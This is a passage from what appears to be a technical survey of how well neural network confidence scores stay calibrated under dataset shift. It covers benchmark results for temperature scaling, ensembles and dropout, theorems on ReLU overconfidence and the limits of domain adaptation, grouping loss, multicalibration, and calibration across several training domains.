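Ovadia and colleagues left out methods that add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs, because some of these need examples of such inputs in advance. Except on ImageNet, an automatic search chose each method's training settings by NLL on held-out source data, so no method had an advantage from tuning on shifted data.

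The main tests used photographs, with a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. Each model classified 80 distorted versions of its test set, made by applying 16 kinds of corruption at five severities. In the tests on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the images were rotated or moved sideways by increasing amounts.

The Criteo data are 37 million records of online advertisements, about a quarter of which were clicked. The network predicts whether an advertisement was clicked from 13 numerical and 26 categorical features. To simulate categories that appear and disappear over time, the researchers replaced categorical values at random, using a higher probability of replacement for a stronger shift.

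The text and DNA tests used inputs from classes that were absent from training. A text network trained on ten of the 20 topics in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, and was then tested on posts from the other ten. A DNA network trained on ten classes of bacteria and was then tested on sequences from 60 others. The networks could not classify these inputs correctly, so the tests measured whether a method keeps its confidence low on them.

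### Results on distorted images

Accuracy and calibration got worse on both image datasets as the distortion increased, for every method tested. The table gives the lower and upper quartiles of ECE across the shifted test sets.

| ECE across shifted sets | Plain | Temperature | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, lower quartile | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 | 0.034 |
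| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 | 0.174 |
| ImageNet, lower quartile | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.022 | 0.017 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 | 0.109 |
| Criteo, lower quartile | 0.041 | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.043 |
| Criteo, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 | 0.085 |
| Criteo, upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.116 |

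On the distorted photographs, temperature scaling had lower ECE than the plain network at every quartile, and on the mildest CIFAR-10 distortions it also had lower ECE than the ensemble. But its benefit shrank as the shift grew. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the plain network's ECE by about 60% at the lower quartile and the median, and by only 38% at the upper quartile. On ImageNet it reduced ECE by 21% at the upper quartile, while the ensemble reduced it by 68%.

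In a blog post with the same title, Snoek and Nado (2020), two members of the team, wrote that temperature scaling "often made things worse on shifted data". If "worse" means worse than the plain network, only the Criteo results support this, not the image results.

ECE alone also makes dropout look better than it is. The next table gives median Brier scores and NLL for the same tests. The Brier score here sums the squared errors over all classes, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

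| Median across shifted sets | Plain | Temperature | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, CIFAR-10 | 0.425 | 0.392 | 0.299 | 0.349 |
| Brier score, ImageNet | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.667 | 0.754 |
| Brier score, Criteo | 0.385 | 0.391 | 0.366 | 0.373 |
| NLL, CIFAR-10 | 1.120 | 0.871 | 0.653 | 0.771 |
| NLL, ImageNet | 2.912 | 2.837 | 2.446 | 3.046 |
| NLL, Criteo | 0.788 | 0.829 | 0.552 | 0.577 |

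On ImageNet, dropout cut the plain network's median ECE by more than half but had a worse Brier score and NLL. Its probabilities were better calibrated but carried less information about the class. The ensemble had the best Brier score and NLL in all three tests.

The ensemble was the best method, but it was still not well calibrated. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 test with a ResNet-18, using distorted images only at the highest severity. The single network had an ECE of 0.034 on ordinary test images and 0.323 on the distorted ones. On the distorted images, dropout had an ECE of 0.251 and a deep ensemble 0.206, both with about 58% accuracy. An average error of about 20 percentage points still makes the ensemble's confidence a poor guide for a hospital that accepts only confident answers.

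### Where the ranking changed

Criteo is the clearest exception. Temperature scaling made the network worse on all three measures, and the ensemble's median ECE (0.100) was no better than the plain network's (0.097). Dropout had the lowest median ECE, and its Brier score became better than the ensemble's once the probability of replacing a value passed 60%.

The NLL figures suggest that scaling did harm by making the network more confident. The plain network's median NLL was 0.788, and after scaling it was 0.829. With two classes, NLL approaches log 2, or 0.693, as T grows. Because NLL is convex in 1/T, no temperature above 1 could have raised it above 0.788. If both medians describe the same network, the fitted temperature must have been below 1. In that case, the network was underconfident on the source data, and the confidence added by scaling was unwarranted on the shifted data.

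Variational inference performed best only on MNIST. It had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test digits, but under strong shift it had the best Brier score by a wide margin because it was less often confidently wrong. Under that shift, temperature scaling did worse than every method except the plain network. On CIFAR-10, variational inference had a median ECE of 0.064, worse than temperature scaling, dropout and the ensemble. Ovadia and colleagues had to remove batch normalisation and use variational inference in only one layer of each block to train the network at all. They could not get the method to work on ImageNet.

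On Criteo, the method's Brier score was 0.512 and its ECE was 0.254 at every quartile. A network that predicted "no click" with near certainty for every advertisement would get almost exactly these scores. The NeurIPS 2019 reviewers asked why the method did so well on MNIST and so poorly elsewhere, and the published paper's only explanation is that the method is difficult to train. MNIST is a small and easy dataset, so the ranking of methods on it is a poor basis for choosing one.

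The last-layer variants of dropout and variational inference need little more compute than the plain network but mostly performed poorly. On CIFAR-10 their median ECEs were 0.136 and 0.135, respectively, slightly worse than the plain network's 0.127. However, last-layer dropout matched temperature scaling on ImageNet. On the text data, both variants gave more confident wrong answers than the plain network.

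The ensemble was best on text and on DNA, although its DNA result was still poor. The DNA classifiers were right on about 80% of sequences from the ten classes of bacteria in the training data. When the test also included bacteria from other classes, fewer than 65% of the ensemble's answers with confidence of 0.9 or more were right.

### Network width and ensemble size

An ensemble of ten has ten times as many parameters as a single network, and a NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the extra parameters alone explained its better results. Ovadia and colleagues therefore trained plain and dropout networks with twice as many filters per layer on CIFAR-10. Under medium and strong shift, these wider networks were no more accurate or better calibrated than the originals.

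Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the number of weights, so the control still has fewer weights than an ensemble of ten. But the researchers also tested ensembles of up to 50 networks and found that five gave most of the benefit, while the fourfold increase in the size of one network gave none. The ensemble's advantage seems to come from averaging networks that disagree on unfamiliar inputs, which lowers confidence on those inputs.

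Five networks still cost five times as much to train, store and run, whereas temperature scaling adds almost nothing.

The team released its code and all model predictions. In *Uncertainty Baselines*, Nado, Band and colleagues (2021) later described that benchmark and several like it as unmaintained in practice, and built a replacement library with 19 methods on nine tasks.

### Why a fixed temperature fails

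A two-class example reproduces the pattern on the distorted images. Suppose a network gives every source input a gap of 4 between its two logits and is right 90% of the time. After a shift the gap falls to 3 and the accuracy to 70%. For a gap Δ and an accuracy a, the temperature that makes confidence equal accuracy is

$$T = \frac{\Delta}{\ln\frac{a}{1-a}}$$

| | Logit gap | Accuracy | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 1.82 | T that would calibrate |
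|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 4 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.82 |
| Shifted | 3 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 3.54 |

The source data give T = 1.82, which is exactly right for the source. On shifted inputs the same temperature lowers confidence from 0.95 to 0.84, so it removes almost half of the error but leaves a gap of 0.14. The network does become less confident after the shift, but not by enough. To stay calibrated at T = 1.82, its logit gap would have to fall to 1.54. In general, a fixed temperature keeps working only if

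$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{source}}} = \frac{\ln\frac{a_{\text{target}}}{1-a_{\text{target}}}}{\ln\frac{a_{\text{source}}}{1-a_{\text{source}}}}$$

Here the left side is 0.75 and the right side is 0.39, and training does nothing to keep them equal. Setting T to 3.54 from the start would not help, because confidence on source inputs would drop to 0.76 while accuracy there stayed at 0.90. Nobody could compute 3.54 from the source data anyway, since it depends on the accuracy after the shift.

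A network that starts out underconfident reproduces the Criteo result. Suppose the source gap is 1.5 and the accuracy is again 0.90, so the fitted T is 0.68. If the shift reduces the gap to 1.2 and the accuracy to 0.70, the plain network's confidence is 0.77 and the scaled network's is 0.85. Scaling has roughly doubled the error, from 0.07 to 0.15. Whether scaling helps under shift therefore depends partly on whether the network was overconfident on the source data.

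A network that is already calibrated on the source gets a temperature T near 1, so scaling changes almost nothing after a shift. This probably happened when Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues tested satellite and aerial images in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026). They froze the weights of 16 pretrained image networks, trained a linear classifier on the output of each, and fitted T on 400 clean images. The classifiers were close to calibrated on clean images, with an average ECE of about 0.036. Under simulated cloud at the third of five severities, the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images had an average ECE of 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. For those pretrained on ordinary photographs, it went from 0.241 to 0.251.

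Ensembles of classifiers helped somewhat at that severity, but for one of the pretrained networks the ensemble lowered ECE by 0.026 at severity 3 and raised it by 0.027 at severity 5. Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows away from its training examples. This roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. Choosing T = 3.54 in the example has a similar effect.

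The benchmarked networks' confidence scores also ranked their answers badly. Under severe distortion, discarding the least confident tenth of the answers no longer raised accuracy, so even a user who needed only a ranking could not rely on the scores.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the logits of ReLU networks, a common kind of neural network, grow and their confidence rises when inputs are far enough from the training data. These networks therefore can't be relied on to become less confident automatically on unfamiliar inputs.

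A ReLU network replaces every negative signal between its layers with zero. This makes it piecewise linear. Its input space divides into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function Vx + a of the input. Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, αx eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From there, the gap between the logits of classes k and l is

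$$\alpha\,(v_k - v_l)\cdot x + (a_k - a_l)$$

where v_k is the row of V for class k. Unless two rows of V are identical, one class has the largest product with x for almost every x, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α. Its softmax confidence therefore approaches 1.

Dividing the logits by T only delays the rise in confidence as α grows. If the logit gap is 0.5α − 1, the confidence without scaling is 0.73 at α = 4 and 0.9999 at α = 20. With T = 1.82, it reaches 0.9999 at about α = 35. No temperature chosen in advance prevents this rise, and neither does a rule that rejects answers with low confidence.

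The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range, so α cannot grow without limit. To test how much of the effect remains, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until their networks were 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1 on CIFAR-10, and then moved the pixel values back into the valid range. The CIFAR-10 network still had more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of the resulting images.

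Ordinary unfamiliar images had a milder effect. The same network had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images, where it was right 91% of the time. Confidence fell to 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, 0.76 on CIFAR-100 and 0.83 on noise that had not been scaled up. House numbers belong to none of the network's ten classes, so its accuracy on them is zero.

Training can lower confidence on chosen kinds of input. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training set and penalised any confidence on them, including on the nearby variant of each image that produced the highest confidence. Average confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.10 on noise, the lowest possible with ten classes, and from 0.80 to 0.26 on house numbers. It stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10. The penalty lowered confidence on inputs far from the source but not on those close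 to it, where most practical shifts lie.

The theorem also depends on the architecture. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples, and Hein and colleagues proved that the network's probabilities become nearly equal far from those examples. Layer normalisation, which is standard in transformers, also matters. It rescales the signals within a layer for each input. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) showed in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that, in the limit of infinite width, a single such layer keeps the network's average output bounded everywhere. Bounded outputs can still give high confidence, since a logit gap of 10 with two classes gives a confidence of 0.99995.

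Uncertainty about the weights can also cap confidence. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed two-class networks in which the last layer's weights have a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ instead of fixed values. If φ is the vector of signals entering that layer, averaging over the weights approximately replaces the logit μ·φ with

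$$z = \frac{\mu\cdot\varphi}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,\varphi^{\top}\Sigma\,\varphi}}$$

Far from the data, the numerator and the denominator both grow in proportion to φ, so z levels off and the confidence stays below 1. The poor results of last-layer variational inference in the 2019 benchmark are compatible with this, because a limit at infinity does not constrain confidence on a blurred photograph and the two methods estimate Σ differently. The cap also does not make uncertainty a measure of distance from the data. *Know Your Limits* (2020) proves that the uncertainty scores of ensembles and dropout on ReLU classifiers also settle at fixed values far away, so they cannot reliably flag unfamiliar inputs.

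Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found the opposite tendency in more realistic conditions. Across eight datasets, including CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-R, predictions moved closer to a constant as inputs moved further from the training data. This constant was roughly the best prediction possible without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the class frequencies in the training set. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the fixed terms added at each layer dominated the output. Adversarial inputs, deliberately altered to fool the network, were an exception.

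Under dataset shift, a network's confidence can fall much less than its accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 test by Zamyatin and colleagues, the single network's predictions grew less certain, with average entropy rising from 0.07 on ordinary images to 0.33 at the highest severity. But its accuracy fell from 94% to 56%, and its ECE rose to almost ten times its original value.

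## Why shifted confidence cannot be calibrated from source data alone

In the 2019 benchmark, a temperature fitted on source data helped less and less as the inputs moved away from the source. Two small constructions show that, in general, neither a more flexible calibrator nor a larger held-out set is enough to fix this. In one, the source data contain the information needed to calibrate under shift but it cannot be recovered from the confidence score, while in the other the source data do not contain it.

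### Two groups with the same confidence

Suppose half of a classifier's source data are scans from a new machine and half are scans from an old one. The classifier gives every scan a confidence of 0.8, and it is right on 95% of the new machine's scans and 65% of the old machine's. Its accuracy on the source data is 80%, so it is calibrated there. It would be underconfident by 0.15 in a clinic with only the new machine and overconfident by 0.15 in one with only the old machine. If a share π of the target scans come from the new machine, accuracy is 0.65 + 0.3π, which equals 0.8 only when π is one half.

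A calibrator that uses only the confidence cannot fix this. Every scan has confidence 0.8, so the calibrator must replace it with a single number c. The error is |0.95 − c| in one clinic and |c − 0.65| in the other. These errors add up to at least 0.30, so one of them is at least 0.15. Both equal 0.15 when c = 0.8, so the confidence calibrated on the source already has the smallest possible worst-case error.

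The argument holds even with unlimited source data. It assumes that the classifier's predictions stay fixed, that its accuracy on each machine's scans is the same everywhere, and that the calibrator uses only the confidence. Covariate shift guarantees the second assumption if the distribution of scans from each machine does not change. Temperature scaling on a two-class network satisfies the third. With more classes, temperature scaling uses all the logits, but the argument still applies to any two groups of inputs with the same logits.

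In this construction, a calibrator can be right in both clinics only if it also uses the machine's identity as an input. The labelled source scans show that accuracy differs between the machines, so the calibrator can then report 0.95 or 0.65 depending on the machine.

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, give the exact condition under which calibration carries over. Let q(x) be the probability that the classifier's answer is right for input x, which covariate shift leaves unchanged. Accuracy at confidence c is the average of q over the inputs that receive that confidence. It is therefore the same on source and target if and only if

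$$E_{\text{source}}[q(X) \mid \text{confidence} = c] = E_{\text{target}}[q(X) \mid \text{confidence} = c].$$

This is much weaker than requiring the inputs to have the same distribution. In their example, the input is a number x, centred on −0.5 in the source and on 0.5 in the target. The network gives the first class a probability of 1 − x²/4, and the true probability is 1 − |x|/2. The network predicts 0.75 at both −1 and 1. About 73% of the inputs with that prediction are at −1 in the source, compared with 27% in the target. But the true probability is 0.5 at both points, so the network is overconfident by 0.25 both before and after the shift.

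The condition is hard to check because q is unknown. Dong and colleagues estimate the true probabilities with an extra output layer trained on source labels, but this estimate is least reliable on the inputs that differ most from the source data.

### Grouping loss

Grouping loss is the spread of true probabilities among inputs with equal confidence. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) give the example of a calibrated cancer classifier that assigns some patients a risk of 0.6. Half of these patients might belong to a subgroup in which everyone has cancer, and the other half to one in which 20% do.

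Under the Brier score, with Y = 1 when the answer is right and acc(c) the accuracy at confidence c, the loss splits into three parts:

$$E[(c - Y)^2] = \underbrace{E[(c - \mathrm{acc}(c))^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{E[(\mathrm{acc}(c) - q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{E[q(1-q)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

Bröcker called calibration loss "reliability". For the two scanning machines, calibration loss is 0, grouping loss is 0.15² = 0.0225, and irreducible loss is 0.1375, which add up to a Brier score of 0.16. A classifier that reported 0.95 for one machine and 0.65 for the other would have a Brier score of 0.1375.

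Grouping loss limits how far a shift can move the accuracy at a given confidence. Let w(x) be how many times more common an input is in the target than in the source, among inputs with confidence c. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|\mathrm{acc}_{\text{target}}(c) - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{source}}(c)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(w \mid c)}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(q \mid c)}$$

where both variances are over the source. The second factor is the square root of the grouping loss at that confidence. For a clinic with only the new machine, w is 2 for scans from that machine and 0 for the others, so its standard deviation is 1. The standard deviation of q is 0.15, and the bound is 0.15, exactly the error found above. If the grouping loss is zero, no reweighting of the source inputs can disturb calibration.

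Post-hoc calibration does not reduce grouping loss. A calibrator that maps different confidences to different values keeps the same inputs grouped together, and one that merges confidences can increase the spread within groups but not reduce it.

Measuring grouping loss directly would require the true probabilities, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They sort the predictions into bins by confidence. In each bin, they use half of the examples to fit a decision tree on the inputs to the network's last layer, which divides the bin into regions of differing accuracy. They then measure accuracy in each region on the other half. The estimate is the spread of these accuracies, corrected for sampling noise and bin width.

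They applied this to 15 networks pretrained on ImageNet. Most had substantial grouping loss on the drawings and sculptures of ImageNet-R, with similar effects on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, but little or none on ordinary ImageNet images. Isotonic regression calibrated one network, a ConvNeXt, on ImageNet-R, but it remained strongly overconfident in one part of its input space and underconfident in the other. A vision transformer with slightly better accuracy had a lower estimated grouping loss. A language model fine-tuned to recognise five topics in questions posted online also had grouping loss on five topics it had not been trained on, but none that the method could detect on the familiar ones.

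The method gives only a lower bound on grouping loss, so it cannot show that a network has none. Its estimates on ordinary ImageNet images are low. If the true grouping loss on the source were also almost zero, a shift that only changed the mix of source inputs would barely affect calibration. Yet image networks become badly calibrated on corrupted photographs. Either the decision trees missed some of the spread, or the corrupted photographs are not a new mix of source inputs. The second explanation probably matters a great deal, because heavily blurred or noisy pictures are rare in ImageNet.

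### Inputs the source does not contain

Suppose every source scan comes from one machine, and tumours appear as bright patches and healthy tissue as dark ones. The target scans come from another machine that prints a stamp in the corner of each image. Half of the target scans have bright patches and half have dark ones. The classifier predicts a tumour whenever the patch is bright.

Suppose a classifier learns from one machine's scans that bright patches are tumours, and is then applied to scans from a new machine. The new machine may work like the old one, or it may print negatives, so that dark patches are tumours. Suppose also that the labelled source scans and the unlabelled target scans are the same in both cases. Any calibration procedure that uses only these data must report the same confidences in both. But the classifier is right on every target scan in the first case and wrong on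 every target scan in the second. A confidence of c is therefore off by 1 − c in the first case and by c in the second, so the error is at least 0.5 in one of them, however large the samples are.

Each of the two worlds satisfies covariate shift, because each has a single labelling rule for both source and target. In the first world, a scan shows a tumour if it is bright. In the second, the same rule applies to unstamped scans, but a stamped scan shows a tumour if it is dark. No source scan has a stamp, so both rules fit the source data perfectly.

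The classifier's predictions are fixed here too. If a procedure could change them, it could label each target scan by a coin toss and report a confidence of 0.5, which would be calibrated in both worlds but useless. No procedure can guarantee accuracy, because whatever labels it assigns to the target scans, its error rates in the two worlds add up to 1.

Slight overlap between source and target does not help much. If one source scan in a million had a stamp, a sample of 50,000 would contain no stamped scans about 95% of the time.

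A machine that prints negatives is far-fetched, and a radiologist would probably notice it, but they would be using knowledge of scanners and tumours that the two datasets do not contain.

### The impossibility of domain adaptation

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, turned this kind of argument into general theorems about accuracy. In domain adaptation, a learner gets labelled examples from the source and unlabelled inputs from the target, and must produce a classifier that works on the target. The theorems concern two-class problems and compare the learner with a fixed class H of classifiers, such as the thresholds on a line, which predict 1 below some point t and 0 above it.

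Two quantities describe how closely the source and target are related. The distance d measures how well the class H can distinguish source inputs from target inputs. It is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that source and target give to any set of inputs on which two classifiers in H disagree. The joint error λ is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. Earlier work had shown that a classifier's error rates on source and target differ by at most λ + d, so training on the source alone works if both quantities are small. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift cannot replace either condition.

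**Covariate shift with a small joint error is not enough.** The theorem applies when H contains at least three classifiers whose positive regions, on some part of the input space, are nested inside one another, as those of thresholds are. Then for every ε > 0 there are a source distribution and a distribution of target inputs for which every learner can fail. For any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling rule satisfies covariate shift and has joint error λ ≤ ε, yet the learner's target error is at least 0.5 with probability at least 0.5.

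The proof can be illustrated on a line from 0 to 1, with ε = 0.02. Source inputs are spread over the whole line, and the label is 1 except between 0.97 and 0.99, where it is 0. All target inputs lie above 0.99, at points where the source has no data, and their labels are either all 1 or all 0. If they are all 1, the threshold at 1 classifies every target input correctly and misclassifies 2% of the source. If they are all 0, the threshold at 0.97 classifies every target input correctly and misclassifies 1% of the source. A nearly perfect classifier exists in either case, but the learner cannot tell which case holds.

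**Covariate shift with a small distance is not enough.** This theorem requires the VC dimension of H, the size of the largest set of inputs that H can label in every possible way, to be much smaller than the number of possible inputs. The conclusion is the same as before, with d ≤ ε in place of λ ≤ ε. In the proof, source and target inputs alternate along a line. Every source input has the label 0, and the target inputs again either all have the label 1 or all have the label 0. Any interval contains nearly the same share of the source inputs as of the target inputs, so d is tiny, but the source labels don't determine the labels of the target inputs between them.

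Both theorems show that no learner succeeds on all the problems that meet the stated conditions. The labelling rule on which a learner fails may depend on that learner, and another learner that happened to guess the right labelling would succeed on the same problem.

In these proofs, no input appears in both the source and the target, but Ben-David and colleagues point out that giving the target inputs a very small weight in the source would not change the result. They also note that when the input space is much larger than the samples, the same input is unlikely to appear in both samples, so almost any labels are consistent with covariate shift. Photographs are an example, since no two are the same pixel for pixel.

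A theorem in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) shows that source data alone can be insufficient even when the overlap is complete. Three points lie on a line, one at the origin and one on each side of it. The outer points have the label 1 and the middle one has the label 0, and each makes up a third of the source. The target consists of the middle point and one of the outer points in equal parts. If the learner has to output a half-space, a classifier with one straight boundary, it can be right on the middle point and either outer point, but not on all three. No number of source examples can show which outer point is in the target, so without target inputs the learner may choose the wrong one and have a target error of 0.5. The two scanning machines posed the same difficulty, because the calibrator could report only one number for two groups. A learner that was free to output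 any function could memorise the three labels.

Unlabelled target inputs would solve that problem, but the number needed can be very large. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove that the total number of examples required grows without limit as the input space grows, even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related. They also describe settings in which most of these examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are often much cheaper than labels.

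### Predicting accuracy without target labels

If a classifier's predictions are fixed, calibrating it on the target data is as hard as estimating its accuracy there. The average of calibrated confidences equals the accuracy, so calibrating the classifier also gives its accuracy. Conversely, if the accuracy is known, using it as the confidence for every prediction makes the classifier calibrated, though the confidences are uninformative. Results about estimating accuracy therefore also apply to calibration.

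Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, determine when accuracy on the target distribution can be estimated. They assume perfect knowledge of the source distribution p_s(x, y) and the target input distribution p_t(x), so their result does not depend on sample size, and they assume nothing about the classifier. Under these conditions, target accuracy is identifiable, meaning that the available information determines it, if and only if the target's labelling probabilities p_t(y | x) are identifiable too.

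Estimating the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the target is as hard as finding the best possible classifier for it. The labelling probabilities and the inputs together fix the accuracy of any classifier. Conversely, suppose that two different sets of labelling probabilities, p and p′, both fit everything known. Take a two-class classifier that predicts 0 wherever p gives class 1 a higher probability than p′ does, and 1 wherever p gives it a lower one. On all these inputs, the classifier is wrong more often under p than under p′, so its accuracy cannot be determined from what is known.

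Some assumptions about the shift are enough to determine the correct confidence on target data. Garg and colleagues define covariate shift more strictly than Ben-David and colleagues, by requiring that every target input also be possible in the source. The source's labelling probabilities then apply to the target. Under label shift, we can work out the target's class frequencies from its inputs, as long as the classes look sufficiently different. But a method that is correct under one assumption is generally wrong under the other, and we cannot tell from the inputs which assumption holds.

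Suppose that half of the patients in the source data are ill, and that a test is positive for 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy. A classifier predicts illness when the test is positive. In the target data, the share of positive tests rises from 60% to 78%.

| | Source | Target under covariate shift | Target under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Positive tests | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
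| Ill among those who test positive | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Healthy among those who test negative | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy of the classifier | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Under covariate shift, the source confidences of 0.75 and 0.88 remain correct. Under label shift, the classifier becomes underconfident about positive tests and overconfident about negative ones. The unlabelled target data are the same in both cases, a column of test results with 78% positives.

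Garg and colleagues use an example with two overlapping bell curves and state that the two assumptions give different error rates for every classifier. That is slightly too strong, because the rates are equal if the two classes are equally common in the source and the classifier cuts halfway between the curves. The conclusion still holds, since it only requires the rates to differ for some classifiers. It also applies to their own method of estimating accuracy, average thresholded confidence, which they acknowledge must fail on some shifts.

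### Confidence scores that survive a shift

Under covariate shift, a confidence score that equals the true probability q(x) of a correct prediction for every input is calibrated on every target. Each prediction with a score of 0.8 is right with probability 0.8, so any mixture of them is right 80% of the time. Within the range of the source inputs, this is also the only kind of score that stays calibrated under every covariate shift. If the score were too high on some region of inputs, it would be miscalibrated on a target made up of that region alone.

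Nobody can guarantee such scores from a finite sample without further assumptions, because most inputs occur at most once. A more modest aim is to be calibrated within many subgroups. This property is called multicalibration, and it comes from research on algorithmic fairness, where the subgroups might be defined by age or sex. For a yes-or-no outcome Y and a predictor f, the requirement is

$$E_{\text{source}}\bigl[h(X)\,(Y - f(X)) \mid f(X) = v\bigr] = 0$$

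for every value v that the predictor outputs and every function h in a chosen collection. When h is 1 for members of a subgroup and 0 for everyone else, this is ordinary calibration within the subgroup. Other functions give different inputs different weights.

These weights are connected to dataset shift through the ratio w(x) of the target's input density to the source's. Under covariate shift, the average of any quantity over the target equals its average over the source weighted by w. So if w is one of the functions h, the equation above implies that the predictor is calibrated on the target. This holds for every target whose ratio is in the collection, so the developer doesn't need to know which one will occur.

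Kim and colleagues introduced this idea in 2022 as universal adaptability, for estimating averages such as the rate of a disease in a population that differs from the one studied. As *HappyMap* (2023) recounts, they proved that a single predictor trained on source data estimates such averages about as well as the best reweighting function in the collection, even though the usual reweighting requires a new calculation for each target. For averages, a weaker property called multiaccuracy is enough. It drops the condition on f(X) = v, so the predictor only has to be right on average within each subgroup. Multiaccuracy makes average confidence match accuracy on the target, but a multiaccurate predictor can still be overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.6.

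*Multi-CATE* (2024) applies the approach to estimates of how much a medical treatment helps different patients. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends the theory beyond averages and proves that multicalibration itself partly carries over to the target. The guarantee depends on the distance between the true density ratio and the nearest ratio the collection can express.

The main limitation of calibrating by subgroup is that the chosen subgroups may not include the ones that matter after a shift. Suppose a predictor is calibrated separately for scans from two machines, and assigns a confidence of 0.95 to scans from the new machine and 0.65 to scans from the old one. It stays calibrated for any mix of the two. But if half of the new machine's scans are of adults, with an accuracy of 0.99, and half are of children, with an accuracy of 0.91, the predictor will be overconfident by 0.04 in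 a children's clinic that uses the new machine. To prevent this, its developer would have had to include age among the subgroups.

Calibration across more subgroups requires more data. With 20 separate subgroups and 15 confidence bins, there are 300 averages to estimate. The 25,000 held-out images that Guo and colleagues used for ImageNet would give about 83 images per average, and an accuracy near 0.8 estimated from 83 images has a standard error of 0.044. Temperature scaling, by contrast, uses all 25,000 images to fit one parameter.

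Multicalibration also does not help with stamped scans. The source data contains none, so their density ratio is infinite and no weighting of source examples can reproduce the target distribution.

### Calibration across several training domains

Source data often come from several places, and the differences between them can suggest what may change in a new one. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, consider a classifier that assigns some patients a 0.9 probability of illness. In one hospital 85% of these patients are ill, and in another 95% are. The classifier is calibrated on equal numbers of these patients from both hospitals, but the difference suggests that it relies on something whose relation to illness varies between hospitals, which they call a spurious correlation. For lung cancer, smoking and signs of infection on an X-ray have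 a stable relation to the disease, while technicians' marks on the X-ray do not.

Wald and colleagues call a classifier invariant if, for each output value, the frequency of the outcome is the same in every training domain. They prove that this is nearly the same as being calibrated in every domain. A classifier calibrated in every domain is invariant, and replacing each output of an invariant classifier with the frequency the domains share calibrates it in all of them without increasing its squared error in any.

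Calibration in each training domain extends to any mixture of them, much as with subgroups. Going beyond mixtures takes stronger assumptions, and Wald and colleagues prove a result for a simple model:

- The outcome is yes or no, and its overall frequency is the same in every domain.
- Given the outcome, the features have a normal distribution. The distribution of the stable features never changes, while the means and covariances of the spurious ones vary between domains.
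- The classifier computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it to a probability.
- The number of training domains is more than twice the number of spurious features, and the domains are in "general position", a technical condition that fails only for exceptional combinations.

If the classifier is calibrated in all the training domains, it must give every spurious feature a weight of zero. It is then calibrated in every other domain of this kind, including ones very different from the training domains. A similar theorem covers predicting a number from features that cause it and spurious features that it causes. In that setting, a model calibrated in enough domains must recover the true causal weights, even if the distribution of the causes shifts.

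This conclusion is much stronger than source data from a single place could support, but it depends mostly on the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires data from at least three hospitals if there is one spurious feature, and from at least 201 if there are 100. An image classifier may pick up thousands. The theorem also assumes that the classifier is a weighted sum of normally distributed inputs, which an image classifier is not, and that it is exactly calibrated, which no finite sample can confirm. Calibration in every domain, like calibration in a single domain, does not guarantee a useful classifier. Wald and colleagues therefore add a penalty for miscalibration in each domain to the ordinary training loss, and report better accuracy on unseen domains in several benchmarks.

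The requirement that the outcome be equally common everywhere rules out label shift, an ordinary kind of shift. A classifier that uses only stable symptoms will still overestimate the probability of illness in a hospital where the disease is rarer than in the source data, as in the earlier example.

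## Recalibrating with information about the target

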